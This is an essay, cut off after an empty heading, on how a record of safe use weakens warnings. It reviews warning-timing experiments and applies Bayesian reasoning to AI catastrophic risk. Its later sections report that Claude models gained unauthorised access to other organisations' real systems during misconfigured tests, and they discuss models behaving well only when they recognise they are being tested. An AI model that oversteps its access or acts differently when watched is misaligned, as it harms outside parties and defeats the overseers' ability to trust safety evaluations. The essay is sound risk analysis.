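People often receive a warning about something they have already done many times without harm. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of syphilis. The United States had 10.8 cases per 100,000 people in 2018. Even if every contact with an infected partner passed on the disease, someone who met partners at random would need 6,418 of them to have a 50% chance of catching it. A person who reads about the dangers of unprotected sex may therefore have years of experience with it without harm.

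The experiments in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) mostly support the idea that a warning works better before safe experience than after it, because people give extra weight to what they learn first (*primacy*). The paper also considered two other possibilities. The order might make no difference, or a late warning might work better because people remember it more freshly when they next choose.

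### The same warning, early or late

Students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Before their first choice, half of the students read a warning that gave the size and probability of the loss. The other half read the same warning after 50 choices, with an added sentence saying that the risk had been there from the beginning.

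In study 1, students saw only the payment from the button they pressed. Those warned early pressed the risky button less often, so they saw fewer of its 13-cent payments, which could have kept them cautious. Study 2 removed this difference by showing the results of both buttons after each choice.

Barron and colleagues excluded anyone who saw the $15 loss, to study only people whose experience had been entirely safe. In study 1, the exclusion was more likely to remove students who took many risks. In study 3, they therefore postponed any loss until the end, so nobody saw one while choosing and nobody had to be excluded. The table gives the share of risky choices in the second half, when every student had read the warning.

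| Study | Results shown after each choice | Warned at the start | Warned after 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (58 students) | Chosen button | 44% | 63% |
| 2 (60 students) | Both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| 3 (46 students) | Both buttons, with any loss postponed | 46% | 71% |

The difference in study 1 could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. In studies 2 and 3, both groups had also seen the same 50 outcomes from each button.

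A late warning was probably better than none. In study 1, the students who were warned after 50 choices took the risk in 84% of choices before the warning and about 63% after it. The study had no group without a warning, so the share might have fallen anyway, but people in such tasks usually learn to press the better-paying button more often as they go on.

A person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule would ignore the order. Under the rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the danger is real by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger is not:

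final odds = initial odds × ratio for the warning × ratio for the safe outcomes

Suppose she starts with even odds that the button is dangerous, and that she is 99 times as likely to read such a warning if it is. Fifty safe outcomes are certain if the button is harmless and have a probability of 0.999^50, or 0.951, if it is dangerous. If the warning comes first, the odds of danger rise to 99 to 1 and then fall to 94 to 1. If the safe outcomes come first, the odds fall to 0.951 to 1 and then rise to the same 94 to 1.

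The order could matter to her only if a late warning provided different evidence from an early one. A student who learns late about a hidden loss might wonder what else the experimenters have concealed and start to distrust the safe button too. To prevent this, the warning also said that students could lose money only by pressing the risky button.

### First impressions and habits

By the 51st choice, the group that had known about the danger from the start was used to pressing the safe button, while the group that had just learned about it was used to pressing the risky one. Barron and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this habit from the effect of learning about the danger first.

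They pooled the last 50 choices from the three studies and estimated how strongly each choice depended on the student's previous ones. Habit had a large effect. A student who had just made five risky choices in a row was about 67 percentage points more likely to take the risk than the same student after five safe choices.

The model also included a baseline for each student's tendency to take the risk, regardless of their last few choices. The average baseline was about 7 points higher among students who had received the late warning. Habit enlarges this small difference, because each risky choice makes the next one more likely. When Barron and colleagues projected the model forward, habits from the first half explained about 80% of the difference between the groups at choice 51 and almost none of it by choice 100. Over the whole second half, the difference in baselines explained 70% to 90%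 of the difference between the groups, and they attribute this part to primacy.

This measures primacy indirectly. The baseline includes everything about a student that lasts longer than a few choices, so it would also include a habit that fades slowly.

They also considered that students used to getting 13 cents might have felt that 10 cents was a loss, since people often take risks to avoid a certain loss. But under the usual assumptions of prospect theory, this could raise the chance of taking another risk by only about 10 percentage points among students who had mostly taken risks, which is far too little to explain the strength of the habit.

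In study 4, 60 students made no choices in the first half. They pressed a third button, which showed what each option would have paid, and began to choose for money only in round 51. This time the timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even the students who had read it at the start took the risk 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning has its special effect only when people make decisions with it in mind. For sex education, they recommend giving the warning around the time when young people begin to face the decision, and possibly letting them rehearse it. They cite a trial in which an interactive DVD about sexually transmitted diseases, which stopped to ask adolescent girls what they would do, reduced risky behavior more than a book with the same information. (A video differs from a book in other ways too, of course.)

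*Better early than never*, a more recent paper with 1,037 participants in three experiments, suggests that real choices may not be necessary for timing to matter. When people both read a description and sampled outcomes, the description influenced them more if they read it before sampling than after. If they read it first, whether they then saw the rare event in their sample made no difference to their choices. The tasks differ, but study 4 was small enough to have missed a moderate effect of timing.

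### Which group chose better?

The students who took more risk were not making a mistake by the standard of expected value. Each press of the risky button was worth

0.999 × 13 − 0.001 × 1,500 = 11.5 cents

on average, compared with 10 cents for the safe one. The safe button is the better choice only for someone who gives the loss about twice the weight that its probability deserves. So an 80% share of risky choices does not show that students underweighted the loss. It shows that the loss had less influence on people who learned about it late.

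Someone who presses the risky button 100 times has about a 90% chance of earning $13 instead of $10. Most of those who don't earn $13 will lose about $2 overall. In study 5, Barron and colleagues gave 50 students a full description of both buttons but no experience of pressing them. Some students had to pick one button for all 100 plays, and 28% of them picked the risky one. The others could divide the plays as they liked, and they gave 24% of the plays to the risky button.

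Barron and colleagues take these answers as a guide to what people want when they have all the facts. On that view, an early warning helps people act on their own preferences because it brings their choices closer to those of the readers. But people who read about a small chance of a large loss tend to overweight it, and someone who judges by expected value would say that the readers were too timid and that the students with a late warning chose about right. The experiment shows that the two ways of learning lead to different choices, but deciding which choice is better requires a separate argument.

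Timing may matter for real warnings too. Cisapride, a drug for stomach problems, went on sale in the United States in 1993 and had about 5 million users by 1995. That year, after reports of 61 incidents, including four deaths, the Food and Drug Administration required its strongest type of warning on the label. According to a study that Barron and colleagues cite, use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users.

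This is consistent with safe experience weakening a warning, but the two groups differed in more than experience. Repeat users knew that the drug helped them, while new patients could try something else without giving up a drug that worked. The warning also concerned people who should not take the drug because of some other condition or treatment. A patient who had taken it for a year without trouble had some reason to think she was not one of them. The doctors who prescribed it may have reasoned the same way.

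Barron and colleagues mention a similar pattern in recalls of defective cars, where people who had owned their car for more than two years were less likely to get it repaired. This pattern too may have other explanations, such as owners thinking an older car isn't worth the trip to the garage.

### When a description contradicts experience

Fifty safe presses hardly contradict a warning about a 1-in-1,000 loss. *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016) examined what people do when a description does conflict with their experience. American online workers chose 100 times between a sure 2 points and a gamble that gave either a larger prize or nothing, and they saw the results of both options every time. Some saw a label on the gamble's button with the correct chance of winning, while others saw a label with the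 wrong chance. Everyone had read in the instructions that the actual frequency might differ from the stated one, and that they should judge the buttons by the points they gave.

The table gives the share of choices in which people took the gamble.

| Actual gamble | No label | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 5 points | 85% | 94% | 70% (label: 20%) |
| 20% chance of 5 points | 21% | 24% | 40% (label: 80%) |
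| 40% chance of 6 points | 48% | 57% | 72% (label: 80%) |
| 40% chance of 4 points | 40% | 37% | 28% (label: 20%) |

The wrong labels shifted choices as if people partly believed them. The gambles on 5 points allow a rough comparison between the influence of the label and that of experience. People took the gamble 94% of the time when the label and the outcomes both indicated an 80% chance, and 24% of the time when both indicated 20%. Changing only the label produced about a quarter to a third of that difference, and still about a sixth of it in the last 20 rounds. Experience therefore influenced choices much more than the label did, but people did not completely ignore the label even after 80 rounds of evidence against it.

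Participants did dismiss the false label when believing it meant missing out on many points. When the gamble had an 80% chance of paying 6 points, a label that gave the chance as 40% reduced gambling in the first 20 rounds, but by the last 20 everyone was gambling about 97% of the time.

Correct labels had little effect. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study concluded that people ignore descriptions once they have experience. If a description and a person's experience both favour the same choice, nobody can tell from the choice whether she used the description. They think the warning about losing $15 had a visible effect because it described a loss that almost none of the students ever saw.

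However, people could test these labels in a few minutes. Someone whose button pays eight times in the first ten presses has good reason to doubt a label of 20%. Hundreds of safe presses would be consistent with a warning of a 1-in-1,000 loss, so someone who discounts that warning after 50 does not have the same justification.

Hertwig and Wulff conclude from several lines of research that experience often influences people more than description when they have both, especially if the description is complicated. In one analysis they cite, most of 14 well-known patterns in choices from description disappeared or reversed after people had made a few choices with feedback, even though the full description was still available. Insurance choices show a similar change. In an experiment with real money, *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard* (Royal, 2016) found that people took more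 risk when they faced an unlikely disaster repeatedly than when they decided once about an identical risk.

### More news about a rare hazard

If people see few disasters themselves, authorities could tell them about those that happen to others. But an accurate report on a rare hazard will consist mostly of occasions when nothing happened.

Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries*, tested the effect of such reports in three experiments. Participants chose repeatedly from sets of safe and risky options, and some also received regular summaries of past outcomes. The summaries made participants underweight the rare event even more, the opposite of the effect expected if people treated a summary like any other description. Whether the summaries covered all the options or only one drawn at random made little difference. Yechiam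 and colleagues suggest that people respond to how often they encounter each outcome, in which case every summary strengthens the impression that the hazard rarely occurs.

Newell and other researchers then built a computer game with three villages and reported the results in 2016. In each of 400 rounds, a player chose a house to live in. Players earned 10 points a round in the safe village and about 15 in the two risky ones, but in the risky villages they could lose hundreds of points if a disaster hit their house. In one risky village, a disaster came about once in 100 rounds and hit roughly 90% of the houses. In the other, disasters came about once in ten rounds and hit roughly 9%. A house in either village therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage per round. The screen showed all these figures throughout the game.

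In half of the rounds, the damage averaged 541 points, which made the three villages equally good on average. In the other half, it averaged 819 points, and the risky villages were worth 25% less than the safe one.

Some players learned only whether a disaster had hit their own house, some learned about all the houses in their village, and some learned about every village. In an article for UNSW, his university in Australia, Newell reported that the players who learned about every village took the most risk. He thought this information had reinforced the impression that the risky villages were usually fine.

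This is surprising because news from everywhere also includes more disasters. Over 400 rounds, the two risky villages should have about 44 disasters between them. A player with full news would hear of all of them, while a player who stayed in the safe village and heard only local news would hear of none.

But when some of the same researchers repeated the comparison between local and full news with 242 students, players with full news did not take more risk. This was a registered replication, so the researchers fixed the prediction and the analysis before collecting the data. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports both this result and the original one. The larger study deserves more weight, because the original experiments had compared these two kinds of news among only 120 people. Yechiam and colleagues' three experiments still suggest that summaries can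 encourage risk-taking, but in the villages more news seems to have made little difference in either direction.

### Moving house after a disaster

Liang and colleagues pooled data from 841 participants in Sydney and Colchester, across seven experiments with the villages, to find out what people did straight after a disaster. Of the 681 whose house was hit at least once, 70% moved in the next round. Moving lost them a few points, so they had some reason to stay unless they preferred another house.

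When a frequent, small disaster had hit their house, 72% of participants stayed in the same village, half of them in the same house, and only 21% moved to the safe village. After a rare, large disaster, 52% left the village, but only 31% moved to the safe one. The other 21% chose the village with frequent disasters, where the risk to their new house was the same. The scale of the disaster therefore affected participants' reactions, even though the screen showed everything they needed to work out that the risks were equal.

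Players were much less likely to move after a disaster hit their neighbours than after one hit their own house. The share who moved rose by 45 to 53 percentage points after a hit on their own house and by 8 to 14 points after a near miss in their village. It did not rise after a report of a disaster in another village, although the players might face the same hazard themselves.

Among the 261 players who were hit three or more times, about a fifth moved to the safe village after any given hit. Any who were hit again after moving must have left, because players in the safe village could not be hit. But this group overrepresents people who prefer risky villages, because they have more chances to be hit. The correlation between risk-taking and number of hits was 0.52.

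Many players in Liang and colleagues' study were never cautious in the first place, as in Plonsky and colleagues' epidemic game. A supplement to the study reports the first choice, which players made after reading the risks but before seeing any outcome. At least half chose a risky village. If safe rounds had then gradually eroded the caution that the stated risks had produced, risk-taking should have risen over the rest of the game, but it did not rise consistently.

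Stated risks seem to have discouraged people less in the village experiments than in Barron and colleagues' studies, perhaps partly because the losses were smaller and the risky options paid relatively more. In Barron and colleagues' studies, the $15 loss exceeded everything a student could earn from 100 presses. In most of the village experiments, a disaster cost 541 points, or about 50 cents at 1,100 points to the Australian dollar. The better-paying villages also offered 50% more per round than the safe one, compared with 30% more for the risky button.

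### Warnings that backfire

The warnings discussed so far concern options that people would have considered anyway. A warning can also bring an option to mind. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) show in *Warning* that such a warning can increase the behavior it is meant to prevent, even if the information is new and important.

Their model combines three observations. Warnings draw attention to the behavior they warn against. That behavior is often rewarding, as when a driver reads a text message and arrives safely. People who learn from experience are not sensitive enough to rare outcomes. The model makes two main predictions. A warning will backfire from the start if people would probably not have considered the behavior without it. With experience, people will engage in the behavior more and more if it rarely leads to a loss.

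A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the first prediction works. Let a be the share of people who would notice a risky link on a web page without a warning, b the share who notice it with one, and d the share of these whom the warning deters. If everyone who notices the link and is not deterred clicks on it, the warning increases clicks whenever

b × (1 − d) > a

Suppose that 5% of people would have noticed the link without a warning, and that the warning raises this to 60% but deters 80% of those who notice. Clicks then rise from 5% to 12%, even though the warning persuaded most of the people who read it. If 50% would have noticed the link anyway, the same warning reduces clicks from 50% to 12%.

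The second prediction follows if, as Erev argues, people consult only a few past outcomes. If 2% of clicks do harm, five remembered clicks will all be harmless 90% of the time, so someone who has started clicking will usually continue. If 30% do harm, that figure falls to 17%, and the person will soon stop. A warning that gets people to try something dangerous therefore has the most lasting effect when the danger is rare.

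Erev and colleagues tested these predictions in an experiment on warnings about risky clicks, and the results supported them. Two further experiments extended the predictions to more complex situations, one with warnings about danger zones and the other with warnings about misinformation. A reader might, for example, stop to look at a false story because of its warning label when they would otherwise have scrolled past it.

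The model also helps to explain why Barron and colleagues' warning did not backfire. Their students had only two buttons, so all of them were already considering the risky one. In the inequality, a was already close to 1, so a warning could only reduce the number of people who took the risk. Similarly, a doctor had presumably suggested cisapride to its first users before they read the label. By contrast, a warning that names an obscure danger to a large audience will reach many people who had never thought of the behavior.

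In Barron and colleagues' experiments, safe experience made a later warning less effective. In Erev and colleagues' model, the warning leads people to an option they would have missed, and safe experience then keeps them choosing it. An early warning is therefore most useful to people who are about to face the choice anyway. To judge whether a warning has worked, researchers would also have to follow people long enough to see what happens after several harmless attempts.

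Delay can change a warning's effect even without repeated choices. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, found that a warning about a product's side effects reduced purchases when people could buy immediately but increased them after a delay. A test of a warning label that ends when participants leave the laboratory could miss this reversal.

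Some warnings probably fail for the simpler reason that they state a risk for a single occasion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of loss per press sounds negligible, but over 100 presses the chance of at least one loss is almost 10%.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* proposes giving people the cumulative probability over a longer period, to encourage precautions such as flood insurance. Newell recommends something similar for natural disasters. He worries that people who hear of a "one-in-100-year" flood will think they are safe for the next 99 years, so he would rather tell them how many floods occurred in each half-century. Such a message gives the same facts as a yearly probability but covers a period long enough to include the rare event.

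## What a record without disaster can show

A person who dismisses a warning after years of safe use may be making a mistake or may have learned something from those years. Laboratory experimenters can easily tell which, because they set the true probability. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so we have to compare the office worker with someone who correctly weighed seven hundred days without a disaster. She has learned from the evidence if her sense of the danger falls about as much as that person's would, but she has made an error if it falls much further, even if the danger later turns out to be imaginary.

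### Counting safe trials

Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the residents near Vesuvius their 0.999, starts from complete ignorance. Before the first trial, every probability of disaster between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If the probability is p, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). For one more safe trial, the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next trial will be safe when the previous n were:

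(n + 1)/(n + 2)

For the office worker this is 701/702, which leaves about a 0.14% chance of disaster tomorrow. The same method puts the chance that the next m trials are all safe at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 365 days that is 66%, so after almost two years without a disaster, the rule still gives a 34% chance of one within a year.

Hardly anyone believes that about a chatbot. The figure is high because she started by assuming a one-half chance of disaster on the first day. Suppose she had started at 1 in 10,000 instead. Under Laplace's rule, that is equivalent to having already seen 9,998 safe days, so 700 more would lower her estimate only to 1 in 10,700. When the event is rare relative to the length of the record, the estimate depends mostly on what the person believed beforehand.

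The rule of three does without a starting belief. It gives the highest probability of disaster that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Setting the chance of n safe trials at 5%,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives a p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true probability were above this limit, there would have been at least one disaster more than 95% of the time. The office worker's limit is 3/700, or about 1 in 233 per day. This is an upper limit and not an estimate, since the true figure could be far lower or zero.

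The vaccination case shows how little a long record may exclude. Suppose the doctor in Hertwig and Wulff's example has given 3,466 doses without seeing a seizure. Her upper limit for the seizure rate is about 8.7 in 10,000. For her own patients, she can reasonably reject the top of the published range (16 in 10,000) but not the bottom (2 in 10,000), which would produce a record like hers half the time. To reject the bottom, she would need about 15,000 doses without a seizure. The leaflet is better evidence than her own record, provided that her patients resemble the children its figures are based on.

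A catastrophe would take far longer to rule out. The experts' estimate of 10% over five years works out to roughly 1 in 17,000 per day. The office worker would need some 52,000 uneventful days, or about 140 years, to bring the upper limit below that figure.

### A danger in every use, or one still to come

Upper limits do not tell her how much to change her mind. For that she needs at least two hypotheses and a starting belief in each. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that every use of the chatbot carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster, and a 90% chance that there is no risk at all. If the danger is real, the probability of 1,000 safe uses is 0.999^1000, or 0.368. If there is no danger, it is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief in the danger:

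(0.10 × 0.368) / (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.039

Her belief should fall from 10% to about 3.9%. After 5,000 safe uses it should be below 0.1%. Someone who still said 10% at that point would be ignoring good evidence.

Now suppose that her 10% belongs to a different hypothesis. She thinks that disaster becomes possible only when AI systems pass some level of capability, and that they have not reached it yet. If she is right, the probability of 1,000 safe uses with today's systems is 1. If there is no danger at all, it is also 1. The calculation becomes

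(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.10

and her belief stays where it was. A million safe uses would not change it either, because both hypotheses predict every one of them.

She may well hold both beliefs. If she gives 10% to the danger in every use, 10% to the capability threshold and 80% to no danger, then after 1,000 safe uses the figures should be 3.9%, 10.7% and 85.4%. Her total belief in some danger falls from 20% to 14.6%, and almost three quarters of that 14.6% is for the threshold. The record justifies some decrease, but a fall to 5% would be too large.

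This is why someone can be satisfied with today's models and still be alarmed about later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is a post adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Its author considers most current language models fairly well aligned, meaning that their aims are close to what people want from them, but is still very worried about future ones. Another good year with the current models would not resolve that worry.

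A sceptic can fairly object that no safe record can weaken the hypothesis of someone who never says where the threshold is, because she can move it a little higher whenever a model turns out to be harmless. But suppose the office worker spreads her 10% evenly over ten levels of capability and expects disaster soon after models reach the dangerous one. Once they have passed five levels without disaster, half of her 10% has gone, and her belief should be 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If she still says 10%, she has changed her hypothesis. Her belief should fall because models have passed five levels, and the number of safe uses at any one level hardly matters.

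### When safe uses are poor trials

Laplace's rule and the rule of three assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that a disaster would be noticed. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Independence matters most when a large number of users is meant to make up for a short record. If a million users each have one safe day, together they have tested for ordinary harmful mistakes about a million times. But they may all use the same model, with the same flaws, under similar conditions. If a disaster requires an unusual condition that was absent that day, their million safe days are closer to a single trial.

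Harm can cluster, as Anthropic's own incidents show. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

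Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of tests and from training, which lowered the rate to 1 in 120 million. The lower rate is reassuring only if the additional records gave the models a comparable opportunity to do harm. The office worker's letters and spreadsheets give her chatbot almost no opportunity to do harm, so they lengthen her safe record without testing this danger.

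Her two years probably also cover several models under the same product name. If the developer replaced the model 60 days ago and she refuses to assume that the new one resembles the old, her upper limit rises from 1 in 233 per day to 1 in 20. That is too strict, since successive models have much in common, but counting all 700 days in full is too generous. The abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Her own use may change as well, and two years of letters are a poor guide to what happens when she lets an agent pay her bills.

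Then there is harm that nobody notices. If people detect only a share d of harmful events, a record with no known harm gives an upper limit of

3/(d × n)

which is twice the usual figure when they detect half of the events, and ten times when they detect a tenth. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026. The company's first search missed it, because that search had overlooked a set of tests with internet access, and staff came across those tests only in August, while they were gathering records to share with METR. For about seven months, then, a count of known incidents would have treated this one as a safe trial. The wider search does count in the company's favour, because it found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

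Detection is harder still if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. As with the capability threshold, a safe model and a model that behaves safely only under observation would both produce clean test results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks that companies use to measure alignment. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

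### If nobody would be left to look back

A safe record may also mislead because people can only look back on disasters that left survivors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, studied this selection effect for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100 km wide asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to look for it. The absence of such a crater therefore does not show that such asteroids are rare.

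Their simplest model has two quantities: P, the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q, the chance that humanity survives it. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On 500 of them there is an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. On the other 500 nothing happens. Of the 550 planets with people on them, only 50 have an eruption in their past, or one in eleven. In general, the share is

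PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of one half is 5.5 times as large as the one in eleven that the survivors see, and the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from the historical record for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Ćirković and colleagues restrict the claim to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still uncertain enough, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Other evidence can correct the bias. For instance, astronomers can search the sky for asteroids instead of counting craters. Ćirković and colleagues name artificial intelligence as a possible cause of extinction but concentrate on natural causes.

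Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the conclusion. He agrees that survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and correcting only for the missing eruptions ignores this.

His argument can be checked with the same value of Q. Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. For any true rate p, the probability of that history is

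11 × p × (1 − p)^10 × 0.1

The 0.1 is the chance of surviving the one eruption. It multiplies the result by the same amount whatever p is, so it cannot favour one rate over another, and the best-supported rate is the observed one, 1 in 11. Compare that rate with one half. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable if the rate is 1 in 11. Given survival, a history with just one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable if the rate is one half, and this is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. (Their own formula for a series of disasters contains the same constant factor for survival.)

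Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, whereas we could not. But she knows the same facts about the Earth's past as we do, so Thomas thinks we should draw the same conclusion about the volcanoes as she does.

Selection does mislead in other cases. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found such people whether or not it protected them. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, he would have learned a good deal. After working through the volcano case, Thomas concludes that our own survival is informative too.

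Part of Thomas's argument assumes that the number of people who will ever live should not affect how we reason about ordinary chances. He expects disagreement about this. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defends the simple estimate from the record, though its author warns that the post may well have missed something, because so many clever people accept the selection effect. Thomas's calculation seems sound for a constant rate, and we can see that a survivor's record has some value without settling the wider dispute.

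For AI, it matters little whether Thomas or Ćirković and colleagues are right. The selection effect matters only for extinction, and the experts Axios surveyed counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, which almost everyone would survive. If the 1-in-1,000 disaster in the earlier example would kill everyone, Thomas's reasoning still lowers the office worker's belief from 10% to 3.9%, while a strict reading of Ćirković and colleagues would leave it at 10%. If the danger lies beyond a capability threshold, her belief stays at 10% on either view.

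### What safe use does establish

None of this makes a long record worthless. It is very good evidence against high risks per use. If each use carried a 1-in-100 chance of serious harm to the user, the probability of 1,000 harmless uses would be about 1 in 23,000. An office worker who feared such harm when she started, and who would have noticed it, has every reason to relax. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to extend that calm to dangers that her uses did not test. (People who consult only a few remembered cases may also learn less from a long record than it can teach them.)

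A record can also test a specific prediction about a model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found the argument inadequate, partly because it relied on a small survey of the model's use and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

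The absence of reports is evidence that the model lacked this ability, because many people had access to the model and good reasons to try, and a success would have been hard to keep quiet. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model had the ability and, if it did, a 10% chance that nobody would have reported it by then. The absence of reports should then lower the chance that it had the ability from 10% to about 1.1%. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence about an ability that a model, or its users, had reason to hide.

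Evidence about one model can apply to the next if the two are similar enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic extended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, but only within a stated scope. The August 2026 report also uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that testing has not revealed.

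The old model's record is more useful for judging a new model when the new one is more likely to share the property that made the old one safe. Suppose the office worker's belief in a danger has fallen from 10% to 3.9% with one model, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that its successor shares that property. If it doesn't, her belief should return to 10%. Her belief about the successor should then be 0.8 × 3.9% + 0.2 × 10%, or 5.1%. Most of the reduction remains, but much less of it would remain if the successor could do things that its predecessor could not.

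Whether a model is safe because of its aims or because of its limits therefore matters a great deal. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgment on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

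The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. The reason for the verdict matters more here than the verdict itself, because if limited capability has kept the models safe, their record is what the threshold hypothesis predicts, and it gives little reassurance about models without those limits.

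Those limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) dealt with a different danger, AI speeding up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning.

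## Whether using AI lowers the sense of catastrophic risk

How far a safe record should reassure the office worker is one question, and whether it reassures people like her too much is another. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. People learn about AI largely by using it.
2. Nothing catastrophic happens while they use it.
3. People treat a catastrophe that nobody has experienced much as participants in experiments treat a rare event they have seldom or never seen.
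4. Users therefore discount the risk of catastrophe, in what they believe or in what they do.
5. This affects decisions about where and how to deploy AI.

The claim that users discount the risk is the hardest to establish. Surveys and records of use are relevant, but none isolates the effect of using AI without incident.

### What people learn from using AI

Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use rose from 33% of US adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, average 20 hours a week with it.

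But people also hold firm views about effects of AI that they have never experienced. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US citizens, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, although 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay because of it. More people expected AI to affect society badly (46%) than expected it to affect their own lives badly (28%). Perhaps people judge AI's effect on their own lives from experience and its effect on society from the news, or perhaps they just think they will cope better than others.

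People who use AI a lot also tend to hear more about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults from June and July. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 53% of those who had not used it. Because heavy users have both more experience with AI and more exposure to descriptions of it, a simple comparison between users and non-users cannot separate the effects of the two.

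The office worker has learned what her chatbot does well by using it, but nearly everything she knows about catastrophe comes from reading. The argument still holds if using AI changes how people respond to what they read.

### Mistakes, break-ins and catastrophe

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, but users often see AI fail in small ways. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, found that participants could name a wide range of risks when asked about specific uses. Some users also know of more serious failures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

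People may take these events as evidence of different things. If the office worker catches her chatbot inventing a figure, she may decide that AI is unreliable and therefore more dangerous than she thought. She may instead decide that something so error-prone will never threaten anyone, or she may correct the figure and think no more about it.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which a self-driving car's own errors reduced people's trust more than errors caused by other drivers or road conditions. But someone can distrust a car's driving without expecting a catastrophe from AI.

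Polls allow a rough check on whether people treat everyday AI errors as samples of the catastrophic risk. If they do, distrust of AI's accuracy and concern about extinction should rise and fall together. In March 2025, 43% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, and 37% were concerned that it would end the human race. YouGov (2025) found that both figures had risen by June, to 50% and 43%. By spring 2026, distrust had fallen to 45%, while concern about extinction had risen to 45%. The two figures moved together only at first, but the later changes are small enough to be chance. None of these results shows how people reacted to the break-ins.

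### From buttons to an event nobody has seen

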